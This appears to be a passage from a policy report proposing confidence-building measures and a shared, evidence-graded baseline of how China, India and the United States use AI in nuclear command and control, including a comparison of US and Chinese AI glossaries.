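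Parallel steps by each pair of countries fit existing relationships better than a joint negotiation. The United States and China could use their AI dialogue and military talks, and India and the United States could use the secure hotlines they agreed on in 2015. China and India would have to add a naval or nuclear contact to their border talks. India and Pakistan could extend their own agreements to AI at the same time. The drawback is that three countries make three pairs to manage, and adding Russia and Pakistan would make ten. If each pair wrote its own form, an Indian duty officer might need one version for China and another for Pakistan. A common template that any government could adopt would avoid this without a joint negotiation.

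Each pair of states would also need to include the right specialists in its talks. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, while the United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The current US-China dialogue grew out of trade talks, so neither group of specialists has an obvious role in it.

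A wider group could take several forms. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes meet, but that group excludes India and Pakistan. Su and colleagues suggest developing ideas at the military AI summits and in the working groups of the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative. They also propose a study under the Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly's First Committee that would ask states which risks concern them most. Such a study would suit India, which prefers forums where it has the same standing as every other state. Pakistan might be willing to join, since it backed the 2024 summit document, which China and India did not. Russia has argued that talks on frameworks for governing AI are premature while states lack a common understanding.

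Broad talks can also fail if they split into separate efforts. Scharre and Horowitz warn that governments unhappy with one code of conduct may start another elsewhere, as happened with rules for cyberspace. The wider group would be most useful if it worked on general principles and left notifications and rules for military encounters to the countries whose forces meet.

Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons together than on other areas of AI or nuclear policy. It also doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three nuclear peers (the United States, Russia and China). India, with far fewer weapons, would fit that model even less well. Parallel steps are therefore the most promising format for official action, with three-way expert meetings alongside them.

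### Which measures ask least

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most demanding for a government. The order is a judgement, since there is no study in which officials from all three countries rank the measures.

| Measure | What a government would have to do | Who might find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations | Publish a sentence close to its existing position | No obvious candidate |
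| Exercises among experts | Let its experts take part | China, if officials want to approve what they say |
| Pledge that AI will not attack NC3 on its own initiative | Limit its own cyber tools | Unclear, because all three keep these tools secret |
| Incident notices | Admit a fault before knowing its cause | China, because of its slow chain of approval |
| Exchange of testing methods | Describe internal procedures | India, which has published least |
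| Rules for uncrewed systems | Change how its forces operate | China and India |

Declarations are the least demanding measure because each government can make one alone and without changing its forces. For the same reason, they would probably change little in a crisis. Exercises among experts are almost as undemanding, and they could show whether the more demanding measures work before any government adopts them.

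Incident notices require considerably more of a government, but only when something has gone wrong, and a government that sends one also protects itself against retaliation for an accident. The three states could start without a joint agreement. Each could publish a blank form, name the office that would send completed notices, and promise to deliver any notice it receives to its own military commanders.

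## What would a shared baseline need?

Talks among China, India and the United States could begin by asking what AI does in each country's nuclear forces and what people do at the same point. A shared baseline would be an agreed, comparable set of answers. The three governments are not known to have agreed on any such document, but SIPRI wrote its February 2026 survey as a foundation for one. Independent researchers could build a first version from public sources, and governments could correct it later without signing anything.

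### Why start with functions?

SIPRI proposes comparing the functions that software performs, because official positions are uneven and keep changing. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked an executive order in which President Biden had called for work on the risk that AI could help someone develop nuclear weapons. China went from referring to nuclear decisions back to referring to "relevant" weapons within about a year. A program that sorts radar signals may stay in use through several such changes. Technical journals, news reports and company announcements also describe functions in all three countries, whereas detailed official policy comes mostly from the United States.

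A question about functions is also harder to answer with a slogan. Any official can say that people control the country's nuclear weapons. But an official who is asked whether software ranks missile warnings has to say yes, say no or decline to answer, and the other governments can compare the replies.

At least one Chinese expert favours a similar method. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks in each. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines. But he expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term and would limit official military talks to general principles for now, so his proposal suits expert meetings better than official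 ones.

SIPRI's survey does not yet allow a direct comparison of the three countries. It groups the Chinese examples under five headings, the Indian ones under four and the American ones under five, and only "autonomy" appears in the headings for all three. Its combined list of 17 functions mixes jobs, such as reconnaissance, with techniques, such as modelling, and qualities, such as manoeuvrability. The list also omits manufacturing, the most direct Indian use of AI in the survey. A baseline would need a shorter list that describes each job in plain words, such as "judging whether a missile warning is real", and researchers would need to look for the same jobs in every country.

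### What an entry would contain

The example below uses the reported Indian use of AI in making Agni missiles. The review date is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Predicting how a missile design will perform, and finding flaws before assembly |
| Step in NC3 | None; the work takes place before the missile enters service |
| Human role | Not found |
| Type of weapon | Agni missiles, which have a well-documented nuclear role |
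| Evidence for AI | Reported in February 2025 by one defence-news website, quoting a laboratory director |
| Government's correction | None received |
| Next review | January 2027 |

The "step" field should use ordinary words instead of "NC3", because the term means different things in China and the United States. Su and colleagues, citing an American study, write that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decisions, and directing and managing forces. If both governments used AI to interpret satellite warnings but not to transmit orders, a Chinese official asked about AI in NC3 might truthfully answer no and an American official yes. Using the six steps from sensing to executing would avoid this misunderstanding.

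For the human role, researchers could adapt a list from the talks on conventional autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations report in which states wanted operators to have enough information, exercise judgement, limit a system's tasks and targets, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. For warning software, the questions might be:

- Does the officer see any data besides the program's conclusion?
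- Can the officer reject that conclusion?
- What happens if the officer does nothing?

The answer to the last question could reveal that a system described as having a person "in the loop" carries on by default.

The baseline needs a rule for dual-capable systems that governments cannot avoid by calling a weapon conventional. It could include any type of missile or aircraft with a documented nuclear version or mission, and record which version has the AI. The entry for China's DF-26, for example, would separate the nuclear version from the anti-ship version. Inclusion should depend on an assigned role rather than technical capability alone. SIPRI calls the American F-22 fighter "technically" nuclear-capable, but the US Air Force does not give it a nuclear mission, so the baseline would leave it out. Where experts dispute a system's role, as they do for India's Rafales, the entry should record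 the dispute.

Each claim also needs its own evidence grade. In the Agni example, the evidence for the missile's nuclear role is strong and the evidence for AI is thin, so a single grade for the whole entry would mislead readers about one of them. The grades could be "officially confirmed", "reported" and "inferred", with separate labels for "officially denied" and "not found".

### Correcting an entry without giving away a secret

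A government that corrects only the mistakes in a baseline may confirm everything else. Suppose the baseline has ten entries on India and three are wrong. If Indian officials deny those three and ignore the others, China will conclude that the other seven are probably right. The officials might therefore prefer not to comment on any of the ten.

Each government could comment on the same field in every entry and on no others. India, for instance, could describe the human role at each step without confirming or denying any particular program. It could also submit a general statement that applies to a group of entries. The editors should print the original claim next to the correction and label the correction as the government's account, since a government may have reasons to mislead.

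A yearly update would probably be enough for large systems because, as Perry World House argues, armed forces absorb AI slowly. But serious errors and official statements, such as India's at the United Nations in autumn 2025, should lead to an update within days.

### The American and Chinese glossaries

The American and Chinese experts in the dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University found early on that they lacked shared definitions. According to Brookings (2025), this limited how precisely they could understand each other's views. They decided to write two parallel glossaries instead of negotiating a single one.

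Both sides published their first lists in 2024. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws on American government documents where possible but has no official standing. The American experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese list is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Its working group included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, so the definitions are unofficial but well informed about military usage. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese definition of "loss of control" comes from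 Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (December 2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | People make informed decisions about using a weapon, know enough to judge whether its use is lawful, and have proper training | Not an official military term; people confirm critical points, such as the target and the strike |
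| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Also called "human control"; human judgement is part of developing and using AI, so that people can supervise, suspend or stop it |
| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest term is the process by which a commander decides after receiving orders |
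| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not follow people's intended goals, or people cannot oversee it effectively |

These differences could cause misunderstandings in a negotiation. The Chinese experts define human control in terms of human judgement, while American officials use "human control" for nuclear weapons and "human judgement" for conventional ones. A Chinese diplomat might accept "human judgement" in a text on conventional weapons and believe the United States had agreed to human control.

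China and the United States could disagree about which events to report through an incident channel because they define "loss of control" differently. Suppose a warning program mistakes sunlight for a missile, and the officer on duty notices and switches it off. The Chinese definition could cover this event because the program failed to do what people intended. The American definition would not, because the officer could still direct the program. China might then expect a report that the United States saw no reason to send.

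The two sides also describe autonomous weapons differently. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary repeats China's official distinction between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that people cannot predict. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order would meet the American definition but fall outside China's unacceptable category.

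Even the American list is inconsistent about whether missiles are unmanned. One definition excludes missiles from "unmanned systems", while another describes a guided missile as an "unmanned vehicle". To count uncrewed systems in a baseline, the three countries would have to decide whether to include missiles.

The glossaries are a useful start, but they do not deal directly with nuclear command. Neither the American list nor the 2024 Chinese list has an entry for NC3, early warning, decision support or dual-capable systems. The American experts do define "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, but a translator could easily confuse this term with "dual-capable".

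### Adding India's languages

India has no part in these glossaries. Its diplomats discuss AI and nuclear weapons in English, so American readers may assume they already understand the terms. But India's definition of full autonomy, with a person out of the loop in the "cumulative" execution of several functions, has no counterpart in the American list. Indian experts should therefore write their own English definitions first and then agree on Hindi equivalents, because the central government works in both languages. As a check, someone who has not seen the original could translate the Chinese and Hindi versions back into English.

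Civilian standards could supply some of the neutral vocabulary. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 covers AI concepts and terms. The Chinese experts note that their country's 2021 white paper on AI standards took its description of an AI system's life cycle from it. India's national standards body regularly drafts its own AI standards. A civilian standard can help define "machine learning" or "testing", but the three states would still have to agree on what counts as an order or a warning.

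### A small example

The table below applies the method to three functions, using SIPRI's survey and the evidence already discussed on American nuclear command and Chinese underwater drones. "Not found" means that these sources contain no clear example, though the country may still have such software.

| Function | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing early-warning data | **Inferred** for missile warning; **reported** for software that combines several radars. Human role: not found | Not found | **Officially confirmed** that AI interprets "vast data streams" at Strategic Command, but not that these include missile warnings. Human role: a person "in the loop" under the 2022 policy |
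| Producing and maintaining missiles | Not found | **Reported** for Agni and Prithvi production. Human role: not found | Not found for missiles; **officially confirmed** for warheads and bomber inspections |
| Operating uncrewed systems near nuclear forces | **Reported**: underwater drones that could wait for submarines in narrow passages. Human role: not found | **Reported**: Indrajaal, an autonomous system for protecting sites such as nuclear installations from drones. Human role: not found | **Officially confirmed**: AI has flown a combat drone beside a nuclear-capable F-15E. Human role: not found for that flight; in planned F-16 tests, a pilot on board supervises |

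In the early-warning row, the Chinese and American entries both cover sensing and assessing, but the Chinese entry is based mainly on inference and the American one on an admiral's statement. India's cell is empty, so the row does not show whether India is more or less cautious than the other two.

The wording of a function can change which countries have entries in its row. Only India has an entry for missiles, and a careless reader might conclude that India leads the world in using AI to build them. If the row also covered warheads and aircraft, the United States would have the best-documented entry, and China's published research at its nuclear weapons laboratory might also belong there. The researchers therefore need to settle the list of functions before they collect examples.

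All three countries have an entry for uncrewed systems, but these entries are the hardest to compare because "near" means something different in each. The Chinese drones could approach another country's submarines, the Indian system guards the country's own installations, and the American drone flew alongside an aircraft from its own air force. A rival would have most reason to fear the Chinese drones. This row should be split into three, for systems that approach a rival's nuclear forces, guard a state's own forces, or operate alongside them.

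### What one official sentence would add

Suppose the Indian government published this sentence: "Software may help sort our missile-warning data, but an officer decides whether to report an attack." India's empty cell would then have an officially confirmed entry, with software at the sensing step and a person at the assessing step. The sentence would not reveal the radar's type or range, how often the software is wrong, or where the officer works.

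The same sentence from China would replace an inference with an official position, and from the United States it would establish whether the "vast data streams" include missile warnings. Readers could then compare all three countries in the first row.

A denial would be just as useful. If a government stated that it does not use machine learning to judge missile warnings, the editors could change "not found" to "officially denied". Outsiders could not verify either sentence. The officer might also have only seconds to decide, so a second sentence about access to the original sensor data would make the entry much more informative.

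### Would openness count against a country?

The United States might have the most entries in a baseline largely because it publishes the most, and a reader who counted them might think it the most reckless of the three countries. That would give governments a reason to disclose less.

The editors should therefore never publish totals or rankings. They should put the same questions to every government and show which ones go unanswered. They should keep copies of their sources, since SIPRI found that much of the online coverage of India's AI meetings had disappeared. These precautions would prevent the worst misreading, but governments would still have an incentive for secrecy. A government that worries little about its reputation could leave questions unanswered for years. India might care more about its reputation, because it presents itself as a responsible nuclear power.

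### Can anyone trust company claims?

Manufacturers can charge more for a product if they call it intelligent, and buyers like to appear modern. SIPRI describes the 26 naval Rafales that India ordered in April 2025 as AI-enabled but adds that the nature of the AI is unclear. It also reports that China's army gave a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises a machine-learning platform for decision-making, but does not establish that the army bought that platform.

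A company's claim should count only as "reported" until the buyer confirms it, and a contract should count as evidence of purchase, not of use. The entry should also record whether the software uses fixed rules, machine learning or a language model, rather than just calling it "AI", because common definitions of AI are very broad. The American glossary defines it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, including recognising patterns and drawing conclusions. The Soviet warning system that raised the false alarm in 1983 might qualify under that definition.

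### Does a list of functions miss what people do?

Two warning centres could install the same program and deserve the same entry, yet differ greatly in safety. Officers at one might compare each alert with the original data and regularly practise rejecting false ones, while officers at the other forward every alert because their superiors punish delay. As Perry World House argues, the risk depends more on the organisation than on the model.

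The questions about the human role are meant to capture this, but researchers can rarely answer them from public sources. In the small table, the human role is missing for every Chinese and Indian entry. Some uses will not appear in the baseline because they leave no public record, such as when a staff officer asks a commercial language model to summarise intelligence without any purchase contract. The baseline can therefore identify where software enters the process, but crisis exercises and interviews with former officers would reveal more about how people use it.

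### Could it help an attacker?

A baseline could be harmful even if each fact in it is harmless on its own. For example, if two entries showed that separate sensor networks used software from the same supplier, an attacker would know that one successful intrusion might affect both. For systems inside NC3, the published version should leave out suppliers, sites, network connections, software versions and error rates.

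This precaution has limits, because the cited sources may contain the same details and a major intelligence service could assemble them without help. The greater danger is that a government would add new details while correcting an entry, which is another reason to restrict corrections to fixed fields. The editors would also have to decide in advance what to do if they found a serious weakness. Telling the affected government and delaying publication would be sensible.

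### Who could keep it?

SIPRI is an obvious candidate because it wrote the survey and already estimates the size of the world's nuclear arsenals. Its latest yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) covers all nine nuclear-armed states and has a chapter on AI. People can use these estimates without any government endorsing them. In India, for example, The Wire reported them in *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*.

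SIPRI wrote that India "may now occasionally" deploy a small number of warheads in this way. The article kept the qualification and put it in italics, but that headline dropped it. To prevent this, a baseline should put each claim and its grade in the same cell, so that they are copied together.

SIPRI can bring many of the right people together. Its workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation attracted diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI and a Chinese arms control association also held a closed meeting in Beijing on space and strategic stability. Experts from seven countries took part, but none were from India. China might still regard SIPRI as a Western institution. In October 2025, SIPRI's governing board had members from India and the United States but none from China.

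Chinese experts helped to create the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, which has met 14 times since 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. It has no Indian members, but an Indian institute could contribute a third glossary without joining the whole dialogue. A United Nations study like the one Su and colleagues propose would give India equal standing, but governments would probably take years to agree on its contents.

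The most workable arrangement would be a single editor, perhaps at SIPRI, with reviewers from one research institute in each of the three countries. The reviewers would not need to agree. If the Chinese reviewer rejected an entry, the editor could print the objection beside it. Russia and Pakistan could be added later without changing the form.

### The least that would be useful

A first edition could cover only the nine cells above, if the functions were better defined. Each cell would need a date, a source, a grade and a description of the human role, even if the description is only "not found". The main terms would need definitions in English, Chinese and Hindi. A few researchers could produce this in months.

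Such a document would be useful even if no government endorsed it. Participants in an expert exercise could start from the same facts. A military planner who saw that the presence of AI in a Chinese missile was labeled "inferred" would have a reason to look for better evidence before treating it as a threat. Diplomats could see which single question, if answered, would fill the most important gap.

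Each government could also fill in the same form for its own forces and keep the result secret. In doing so, it might find that it did not know where AI contributed to its own warnings and advice, and it could correct that without telling anyone. Su and colleagues recommend that any future review of nuclear safeguards, like the one the United States conducted in 2022, consider failures of AI models.
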